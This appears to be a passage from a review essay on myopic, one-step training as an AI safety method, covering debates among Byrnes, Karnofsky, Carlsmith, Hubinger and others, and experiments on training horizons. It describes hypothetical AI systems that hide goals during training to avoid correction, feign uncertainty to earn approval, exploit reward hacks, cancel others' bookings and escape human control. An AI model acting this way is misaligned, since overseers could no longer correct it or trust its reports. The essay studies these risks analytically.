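Demski instead tried to define myopic training. He thought asking only whether a method adds up rewards was superficial, since one-step imitation of a long-horizon agent teaches the same behavior. He started from the benefit Shah claimed for approval. On this view, training is myopic if small errors in its objective are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results.

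Demski applied this to *HCH*, a hypothetical setup in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Suppose a system learns to imitate HCH from a slightly faulty objective. If the errors in its answers are independent, 1% of a thousand answers may be wrong and the rest are unaffected. But if many answers build on a mistaken belief about human values, that one mistake can spoil nearly all of them. Demski considered independent errors acceptable, but thought the second kind was as bad as the errors in ordinary reinforcement learning.

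He was not sure how to turn this into a definition. As it stands, it describes the benefit designers hope for, so they can't use it to tell in advance whether a training scheme has that benefit.

### From predicting the audit to caring about the future

Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's version of process supervision keeps training from gradually reinforcing harmful actions in the world. He calls this the less hard of two problems. The very hard one is an AI that never seeks power during training, not even slightly, and then suddenly does. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, he argues that one-step training leaves this second problem open:

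1. Forecasting consequences helps an AI predict how an auditor will grade its next proposal.
2. An AI that makes such forecasts will probably come to care about some of what it forecasts.
3. Training doesn't remove these concerns while they lead to proposals that auditors like.
4. In a new situation, the concerns and the grades can come apart, and training may then correct the AI too late.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A manager grades an email partly by how they expect the venue to respond. If those expectations are at all accurate, the AI's own forecast of the response helps it predict the grade.

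The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which in turn depends on what future AI will be like. Byrnes has in mind a system that learns a model of the world along with a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. He expects such systems to follow a rule of "finders keepers", in which the first value function that fits the past rewards tends to stay, even if others fit equally well. "The workshop gets a good room" might predict the grades as well as "the manager will like this email". An AI that learned the idea about the room first could end up caring about the room. Byrnes warns that readers who expect future AI to resemble agents built on language models may reach a different conclusion.

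Under the third premise, the AI is like the assistant that wants a program to stay useful for years. Byrnes concedes that training will discourage the AI from giving up reward now for reward at later steps. But caring about the room usually helps the AI write better emails, so each good grade strengthens that concern.

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose the assistant discovers that it can free up the ideal room by canceling another company's booking. The manager would give this proposal a very low grade, but in Karnofsky's version people audit only a small, random share of proposals. If they audit 2%, the first such proposal has a 98% chance of going ahead. Training would get many more chances to correct the assistant's hotel bookings, but a single successful escape from human control may end those chances, and Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable AI could escape on its first try.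 Auditing every proposal would help if the auditors recognized the dangerous one.

The argument applies only if the AI does a lot of thinking within each step. Byrnes is more worried about an hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad than about a single pass through GPT-4, though he can't say where the danger begins. During long private thought, one-step grades encourage the AI to plan, invent strategies, work out how the audit will go and notice gaps in its own knowledge. An AI with long-range goals could use the same skills to make its proposal the first move in a harmful plan.

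Such an AI would never have practiced planning outside its sealed setting. Byrnes doesn't think this would stop it from doing so, and he offers an analogy, though he isn't sure it helps. If people were living in a simulation, nothing outside it would ever have rewarded them, yet a few people think about how to influence whatever might be outside.

In a comment that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky called this kind of trouble "noticeably less likely" than trouble from training that reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes. He thought there was a significant chance that the first kind would never arise under process supervision.

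Byrnes thinks this optimism rests on a different assumption, that training consists almost entirely of imitating human text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. An AI trained this way would probably plan only toward ends people typically pursue, using means people typically use, which rules out a coup against humanity. Process supervision adds nothing to this argument, and letting the AI brainstorm privately for hours may weaken it. Byrnes also doubts that such training would be enough to produce AI as powerful as the kind he has in mind.

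Karnofsky also suggested that process supervision may leave fewer misleading goals that fit the rewards. Byrnes says this may be true, but that it would only show outcome supervision is worse. Karnofsky's comparison is convincing, because training on long-range outcomes rewards an AI for pursuing them, while one-step training at most lets a long-range goal survive, but how likely such a goal is to arise under one-step training remains a matter of judgment. Byrnes would rather intervene directly on the AI's goals, for example with tools that interpret its internal computations.

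### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without assuming one particular design for future AI. He imagines training an AI to collect as many gold coins as possible in an incentivized episode of ten minutes. The AI could still learn to want as many gold coins as possible over all time, since this goal may earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

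He gives several reasons why training might settle on the longer goal:

- A goal without a time limit may be simpler, and training may favor simple goals.
- The simpler goal may free up capacity that the AI can use to collect coins, so that it earns slightly more reward.
- Training may not be strict enough to eliminate a goal that earns slightly less.
- The designers may want a long-range goal, and reward actions now for how much they seem likely to help later.

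The last case resembles MONA's far-sighted approval. If a company rewards an AI for actions that look good for long-term profit, the AI may learn to seek approval. But if the overseers judge well enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. Approval based on forecasts can therefore favor a long-range goal even when the incentivized episode is short.

Designers can test for some of these goals. They could let the gold-coin AI invest its coins in something that pays out after an hour. An AI that wants coins over all time would invest and have fewer coins after ten minutes, so training would push against its goal. This works as long as the AI acts on its goal in the test.

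An AI that understands its situation may have a reason to hide long-term goals during short-horizon training. Carlsmith reprints an example of a robot that wants to go to location B, but whose designers train it to go to location A. The task runs for two training episodes, then three more in which nobody updates the robot. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it gets only one visit, whereas going to A twice and then to B gets it three. A robot that cares about all five episodes therefore has a reason to hide its goal during training, while one that cares only about the present episode goes to B immediately and training corrects it.

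Carlsmith uses the word *schemers* for AI systems that try to get high rewards during training so that they, or other AI systems, will have power later. He thinks it is useful to shape an AI's goals before the AI understands that it is in training, because until then it can't deliberately hide them. A short training horizon removes one way for long-range goals to arise, but it doesn't help training correct a goal that the AI is hiding.

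### How far ahead language models prepare

Language models trained to predict the next token offer some evidence about how the training horizon affects a system's internal computation. In an artificial task with sine functions, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer computed numbers it would need only later, while a myopically trained one did badly. They distinguish two ways earlier computation can help with later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for later use that doesn't help with the present token. With *breadcrumbs*, what the model computes for the present token also turns out to be useful later.

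To measure pre-caching, they compare two kinds of training. Let ℓ(i) be the error in the prediction at position i of a text with n positions. The computation at position i adjusts to reduce the following errors:

Ordinary training: ℓ(i) + ℓ(i+1) + … + ℓ(n)

Myopic training: ℓ(i), with the earlier computation held fixed

The *myopia gap* is the difference in total error between the best myopic model and the best model of any kind. If it is close to zero, the model can do without pre-caching. Wu and colleagues estimated the gap by training models with the architecture of GPT-2 from scratch on real text:

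| Model | Average prediction error (cross-entropy) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts only the present token, using a frozen ordinary model's earlier computation | 3.26 |
| Sees only the present token | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the present token, but fell behind as the text grew longer. The third model's advantage of only 0.02 suggests that the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the present token to prepare for later ones.

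The gap grew with size among the Pythia models, but these experiments started from models that had already gone through ordinary training. Part of the loss may therefore come from disrupting computations the models had already learned.

These results are good evidence that a short training horizon can make computation short-sighted. In the sine task, however, preparing for later tokens does not improve the present prediction. With far-sighted approval, thinking about later steps does help to earn the present reward. That is closer to breadcrumbs, where a system trained only for the present still produces something useful for the future.

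Later work found more preparation in models with ordinary training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its language models chose the rhyme word for a line of verse before writing the line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a more general test. The test takes what the model has computed before it starts its answer, compresses it into a short code, and measures how much information the code carries about tokens increasingly far ahead.

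The result depended on the task. When the model had to produce text that followed an artificial grammar, the code mostly carried information about the next few tokens, and the amount fell steadily for tokens further ahead. On a path-finding task with long paths, the code also carried a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens. This makes sense if the easiest way to find the path is to work backward from the goal, since the model then has to work out much of the route before it can name the first move. The pattern appeared both in models trained to predict one token at a time and in models trained to predict several.

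None of these models shows that strictly myopic training produces planning, because ordinary next-token training also rewards preparation for later tokens.

The tests also don't show whether a model has goals for how the text turns out. It may work out a route in advance only because this helps it predict the route. To detect such a goal, researchers would have to let the model make a worse prediction now in exchange for something later, as Krueger and colleagues did with rewards in their version of the prisoner's dilemma.

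### Long-range problems without long-range goals

If a system with myopic cognition could solve long-range problems, designers could have its abilities without giving it a motive to hide its goals. In November 2021, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), proposed a plan for safe advanced AI built with current machine learning methods ("prosaic" AI) in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. The first step was to find a simple, natural class of systems that can do everything people need from powerful AI but never have a reason to deceive anyone. His best guess was a system that cares only about its next action.

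Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was more pessimistic about such plans, replied that the whole difficulty lay in this first step. If people ask for a design of microscopic machines that will have coordinated effects over hours and days, whatever system produces the design has to deal with those effects. Yudkowsky thought it made no difference whether the system's parts looked short-sighted, just as it makes no difference that a computer's transistors contain no models of the future.

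A commenter called TekhneMakre described a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the wording. By this law, a system whose plans succeed in bringing about specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences must have reasoned about such consequences. Turner later gave an argument for this. If one of two roads to a store may be closed and someone always gets there, their plan must respond differently depending on which road is closed. A plan to change the world in a major way has to deal with far more obstacles, which may include the designers' attempt to shut the system down.

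Hubinger agreed with the law but thought it didn't address his point. In his example, the system's goal is to take the action HCH would take. It may reason at length about distant consequences, because HCH would consider them, but it does so only to match HCH's action. Similarly, someone trying to guess a chess champion's next move may have to think ten moves ahead without caring who wins.

Another commenter, dxu, objected that a system that imitates a far-sighted process well enough to be useful will also imitate any deception in it, while a less faithful imitation probably won't be powerful enough. Hubinger answered that designers should choose a process that isn't deceptive, such as HCH, and have a system imitate it because running the process directly would be far too inefficient.

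This is a reasonable answer if such a process exists. Hubinger conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough for the hardest tasks. He proposed more powerful objectives, such as choosing the hypothesis that best combines HCH's initial judgment with the evidence, but he thought they would be safe only for a myopic system. Yudkowsky also expected the copies to be imperfect. He said imitations of a trustworthy person, scaled up to do vast amounts of work, would kill everyone.

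Hubinger agreed that this is a legitimate worry about a system that merely behaves like the person, since such a system probably has some other goal that happens to lead to similar behavior. His proposal was about a system whose goal is to imitate the person.

Ngo then asked why training would produce that goal, since a system that learns to imitate HCH has to do long-term planning anyway and might more naturally learn HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that simply training a system to imitate HCH would most likely give it the wrong goal. TekhneMakre argued that a system able to reason about distant consequences will also pursue some of them by default, and Hubinger agreed, "by default but not by necessity". So even Hubinger, the main defender of myopic systems, did not expect a myopic objective to produce them automatically.

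The rest of Hubinger's plan therefore begins with building tools to check whether a system belongs to the myopic class, at least while it isn't deceptive. Developers would use these tools early in training, before the system can deceive, and then train it only in ways that keep it in that class. Hubinger guessed that building the tools would be the hardest part.

Hubinger cited LCDT as evidence that a myopic system is possible. Under this decision rule, a system assumes that its actions can't influence other agents, so it has no incentive to deceive them. Joe Collman, another commenter, agreed that the rule removes the incentives Hubinger wanted to remove, but expected it to make the system too broken to be useful. To imitate HCH, the system would have to simulate people. Under LCDT, it would assume that its changes to the rest of the simulation can't affect those simulated people, and so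 would reason badly about its own simulation.

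## What a short horizon costs in capability

An overseer using a long horizon can wait for the result and let training determine which steps led to it. With a one-step horizon, the overseer has to predict which steps will lead to good results. Except by luck, training then favors a long-range strategy only if the overseer sees the value of its steps in advance.

Ngo described an agent that sends an email when its supervisor can't tell whether the email is any good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give 0 points and reward the agent later if a helpful reply arrives. In one-step training, the supervisor has to judge the email before the reply. This makes less difference for plans that take decades, since nobody can wait that long to give feedback under either method. The short horizon reduces capability most where good results arrive soon and are easy to recognize.

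### Move 37

Go is such a case. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human overseer couldn't have predicted how much it would help. They expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition".

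To train AlphaGo, DeepMind needed only a simple program to determine who had won. Ngo argued that an overseer who had to approve of each move would have needed to understand its advantages first, and that this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he returned he thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to see some of the point once it was played. An overseer with time to think might therefore have given it reasonable approval, though perhaps not the highest.

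Filan finds better examples in the opening, where Go programs overturned much of what people thought they knew. Some of the programs' opening moves look bad until one plays out about ten more. A typical game has around 200 moves, so a horizon of ten, or an overseer who looks ten moves ahead, might recover much of the capability that one-step training loses.

Go also has a perfectly specified reward, so Move 37 shows what an overseer gives up when the reward is right. When a reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be excellent, or it could be a hack. A short horizon makes both harder to learn, so the same restriction that reduces capability also improves safety. In the MONA experiments with flawed rewards, the short-horizon agent even wrote better programs.

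### Steps that an auditor can't value

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes asks how much more powerful a company's AI could be if the company ignored Karnofsky's restrictions. This difference is the *alignment tax*, the capability lost by using a safety method. Byrnes expects it to be very high for AI capable of transforming society, perhaps so high that the restricted AI could do nothing significant. In 2023 he acknowledged that it might be zero or negative for the systems of the time, which weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from mistakes.

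His argument starts from how strange a perfectly trained one-step system would be. Even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss, but this AI would write each email as if the world were about to end and its boss would then judge that email alone. It would care whether anyone read the email only because the boss might consider that when judging it. Since the AI has no interest of its own in the project, all the direction has to come from the auditor's judgment.

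Suppose the AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. To know whether this is a good question, the auditor would need to understand the design so far, aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Byrnes says she must be able to pick a good proposal out from a thousand or a million similar but unhelpful ones, not just confirm that it's good when she sees it, because the AI has no other reason to choose it. He expects the project to go worse than if she did it herself, unless her audits amount to redoing much of the work.

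This standard seems too strict for an AI that starts with useful habits. When several proposals would score equally well, one-step training doesn't change which one the AI already prefers. Lindner gave a similar explanation for why a language model might keep writing reasonable tests under MONA. But these habits become less reliable the more strongly training optimizes for the audit. Byrnes also has in mind AI that learns mainly by reinforcement rather than by imitating people.

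Auditors also have trouble judging steps that an AI takes to resolve its own uncertainty. In another example, an AI working on cheaper lidar proposes buying a laser safety standard for $225, saying it isn't sure how to calculate the legal limit for certain pulses. It may already know the answer and claim to be unsure because such proposals score well.

The auditor can ask whether she would be unsure in the AI's place, but her uncertainty is a poor guide to the AI's. The AI knows the history of the project, while she has more time for this one step and a lifetime of other experience. One-step training therefore favors purchases that look likely to resolve the AI's confusion, whether or not they would. With a long horizon, a purchase gets credit if the project goes better afterward, so nobody has to know what the AI knew. Tools that could detect the AI's uncertainty from its internal computation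 would also solve the problem, but Byrnes assumes that the auditor doesn't have them.

He says another loss is the steps that are good for reasons no human understands, such as move 37. Long audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss, but he doubts they would eliminate it. He adds that people may want to give up such steps, and he worries that there are good counterarguments to his complaints and he hasn't tried hard enough to find them.

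### Judging actions, results and ideas

Ngo argued that people find it easier to judge results than to say how much an action is worth. They can judge a speech better after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft, and a startup idea better after someone has tried it. To give useful approval in advance, a supervisor has to foresee every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn to use. Ngo concluded that the supervisor must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

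Shah agreed that if people could specify rewards correctly, asking them for approval instead would be a significant handicap. His answer was to build a stronger overseer. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers hard questions by dividing them among copies of an AI system. In *debate*, two AI systems argue and a person judges, so the judge and one debater together oversee the other.

The agent can become superhuman without having to surpass an overseer of this kind. It can also find strategies that the overseer hadn't found but would have, given enough time. Shah saw a use for training a separate agent because it is faster than the overseer.

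Ngo replied that he had been assuming a more intelligent supervisor, and that a debate about which action to take would still go much better if the judge could see later results. He also saw no reason why an amplified overseer should produce approval for one-step training instead of rewards for long-horizon training. He expected evaluation to take far more resources than any other part of amplification, so an overseer who could correct early mistakes later would save a lot of effort. The two left the question open because the answer depends on how well amplification works, but Ngo said he would view short horizons more favorably if long-range credit assignment proved to be a major bottleneck.

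Lindner is more optimistic because he thinks judging an idea is easier than inventing it. He told Filan that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have come up with it. He therefore thinks MONA could produce systems well beyond human level, for example ones good enough to automate AI alignment research. He doesn't claim they would match what outcome-based training could achieve with a well-specified reward.

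Ngo and Lindner can both be right. If judging an action is harder than judging a result but easier than inventing the action, one-step training should do better than imitating people and worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with a good reward.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorem by Farquhar and colleagues about ideal approval has a counterpart for ordinary experts, and both fit this picture. Let V(s) be the average return that some expert would collect from situation s onward, and suppose the overseer's approval for an action is the average V(s′) of the situations s′ it can lead to. MONA then chooses the action a with the highest

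r(s, a) + average of V(s′)

This is the return from taking action a and then letting the expert finish the task.

With a perfect expert, the sum is the best return still possible after each action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest sum therefore has an optimal policy over the full horizon.

With an ordinary expert, the proof starts with the case where the agent makes one choice and the expert takes over afterward. The expert's own action is among the agent's options, so the agent's choice is at least as good. The same holds at the next step, so letting the agent make that choice too can't lower the expected return. Repeating this until the end of the episode shows that an agent making every choice does at least as well as the expert on average, whereas perfect imitation would only equal the expert.

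The agent may still improve on the expert less than it could. Suppose a task has two steps and all the points come at the end. After opening A, the most anyone can earn is 5 points, and the expert earns them. After opening B, the expert would earn 4 points and overlook a move worth 9. The approval is therefore 5 for A and 4 for B, so the agent opens with A and earns 5. If it started after B, it would learn to take the 9 points, because at the last step it learns from the actual reward, but nothing in its training favors opening with B.

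The overseer could recompute the approval from what the agent now achieves, which would raise the approval for B to 9. Repeating this step is a standard way to improve a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. But it bases approval on the agent's results, so if the 9 points come from a hack, training will now teach the agent to prepare for the hack.

Real overseers can't meet the conditions of either theorem. Ideal approval requires knowing how well a perfect agent would do from every situation, and an overseer who knew that would have little need to train an agent. The second theorem still requires knowing exactly what the expert would achieve, even in situations the expert would never enter. Training favors actions with high approval, so it tends to find the ones the overseer overrates. If each approval can be wrong by up to 0.1 points, the agent may choose actions up to 0.2 points worse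 than the expert's at each step, and could end up 10 points behind after 50 steps.

Both theorems also assume that training finds the best one-step choice every time, and they measure success by the reward, whether or not the reward captures what people want.

Filan proposed an experiment to measure the gap between the guarantee and full optimization. Researchers would train a Go program using approval from a model that evaluates positions about as well as a 5-dan amateur, a strong player but far below professional level. They could then see how far the program surpassed the amateur. Go would be a good test of capability because the winner of each game is clear. Lindner liked the idea, but nobody had run the experiment by the time of their 2025 interview.

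### How developers train agents for long tasks

In published work, researchers have mostly tried to make long horizons work. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers from 2024 to mid-2026 on language model agents and long tasks. They find that as tasks get longer, a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier signal for each step.

Researchers have responded by dividing the credit more finely or by adding rewards along the way. One method assigns credit to segments, which are longer than a token but shorter than the whole attempt. Another compares related attempts to find which steps affected the outcome. AgentPRM scores an agent's steps for promise and progress, while SWE-TRACE grades the steps of software engineering agents against written criteria. The best choice depends on the model. In one study, smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in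 stages and from extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster with simpler, frequent rewards.

In the training methods the survey covers, success still means completing the task. This fits Lindner's observation that developers who reward individual steps typically optimize the sum of the rewards. Chen and colleagues describe step-level feedback and credit assignment as the field's central technical problem. The difficulty of credit assignment counts somewhat in favor of short horizons, because Ngo's argument assumed that agents are good at it. But researchers have mostly tried to solve the problem while keeping the long horizon. The leading AI companies' practices are less certain, because the survey under-represents unpublished industrial work.

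### Writing a report one paragraph at a time

Shortening the horizon can also speed up learning. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write long reports and compared a single reward for the whole document with a separate reward for each paragraph.

In the paragraph version, the model receives a question, a section title and the text so far, then writes eight candidates for the next paragraph. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on three criteria: how well it follows the outline, fits the preceding text and addresses the question. Training makes candidates with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The scores of later paragraphs don't count, so the horizon is one paragraph.

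The table gives overall scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions that call for long reports.

| Model | Before training | One reward for the document | One-step rewards for paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 31.16 |

Training was also more stable with the paragraph method. With a single final reward, it collapsed around step 80. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented the collapse, but quality on held-out tasks then leveled off at about 3.3, compared with 4.3 for the paragraph method. For Qwen3-8B, the paragraph method reached the target quality in 300 steps and 4.4 hours, while document-level training was still unstable after 450 steps and 5.6 hours. It used about 16% more tokens overall.

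The same Gemini model supplied the rewards and judged the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly. But a Qwen model ranked the methods in the same order. Human annotators also preferred the paragraph method, giving it an average rank of 1.84 out of 3, against 2.41 for the document reward and 2.72 for the untrained model.

The main comparison changes both where the reward is placed and how long the horizon is. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of paragraph scores but credited every paragraph with the sum of the scores. This version scored 34.16 on DeepResearch Bench, so about a third of the improvement over the document reward came with the paragraph scores and the rest with the switch to one-step credit. On WritingBench, the model scored 63.7 with the document reward, 68.8 with summed paragraph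 scores and 70.6 with one-step credit, so the paragraph scores accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring later rewards. In the summed version, the fifth paragraph also gets credit for the first four, which adds noise that the one-step version avoids. The researchers used more samples to reduce this noise and argue that it can't explain the whole gap. But they didn't test the obvious alternative, in which each paragraph gets credit only for itself and later paragraphs. Some of the gain may come from dropping past scores, which has no downside, rather than future ones.

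Smaller segments weren't always better. Splitting reports into two, four and six segments gave scores of 34.26, 35.64 and 36.95, but with eight segments the score fell to 33.20. Xu and colleagues suspect that very small segments make it harder to keep the document coherent. Removing the score for fitting the preceding text lowered the larger Qwen model's result from 38.84 to 36.04.

These results are good evidence that a short horizon can make learning more efficient when an evaluator can recognize good steps. They fit Byrnes's concession that the alignment tax may be zero or negative for weaker systems. But the models received an outline in advance, so someone else had already done much of the long-range planning. Each paragraph also had qualities that Gemini could judge from the text so far.

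In a report, the equivalent of move 37 would be a paragraph that looks weak or out of place when the model writes it but makes the rest of the report much better. One-step training would discourage that paragraph if the evaluator missed its purpose, while long-horizon training could reward it for improving the rest of the report. Xu and colleagues didn't test for such cases, so higher average scores on ordinary reports are weak evidence of how much capability a superhuman system would lose if it could learn only what its overseer already knew how to value.
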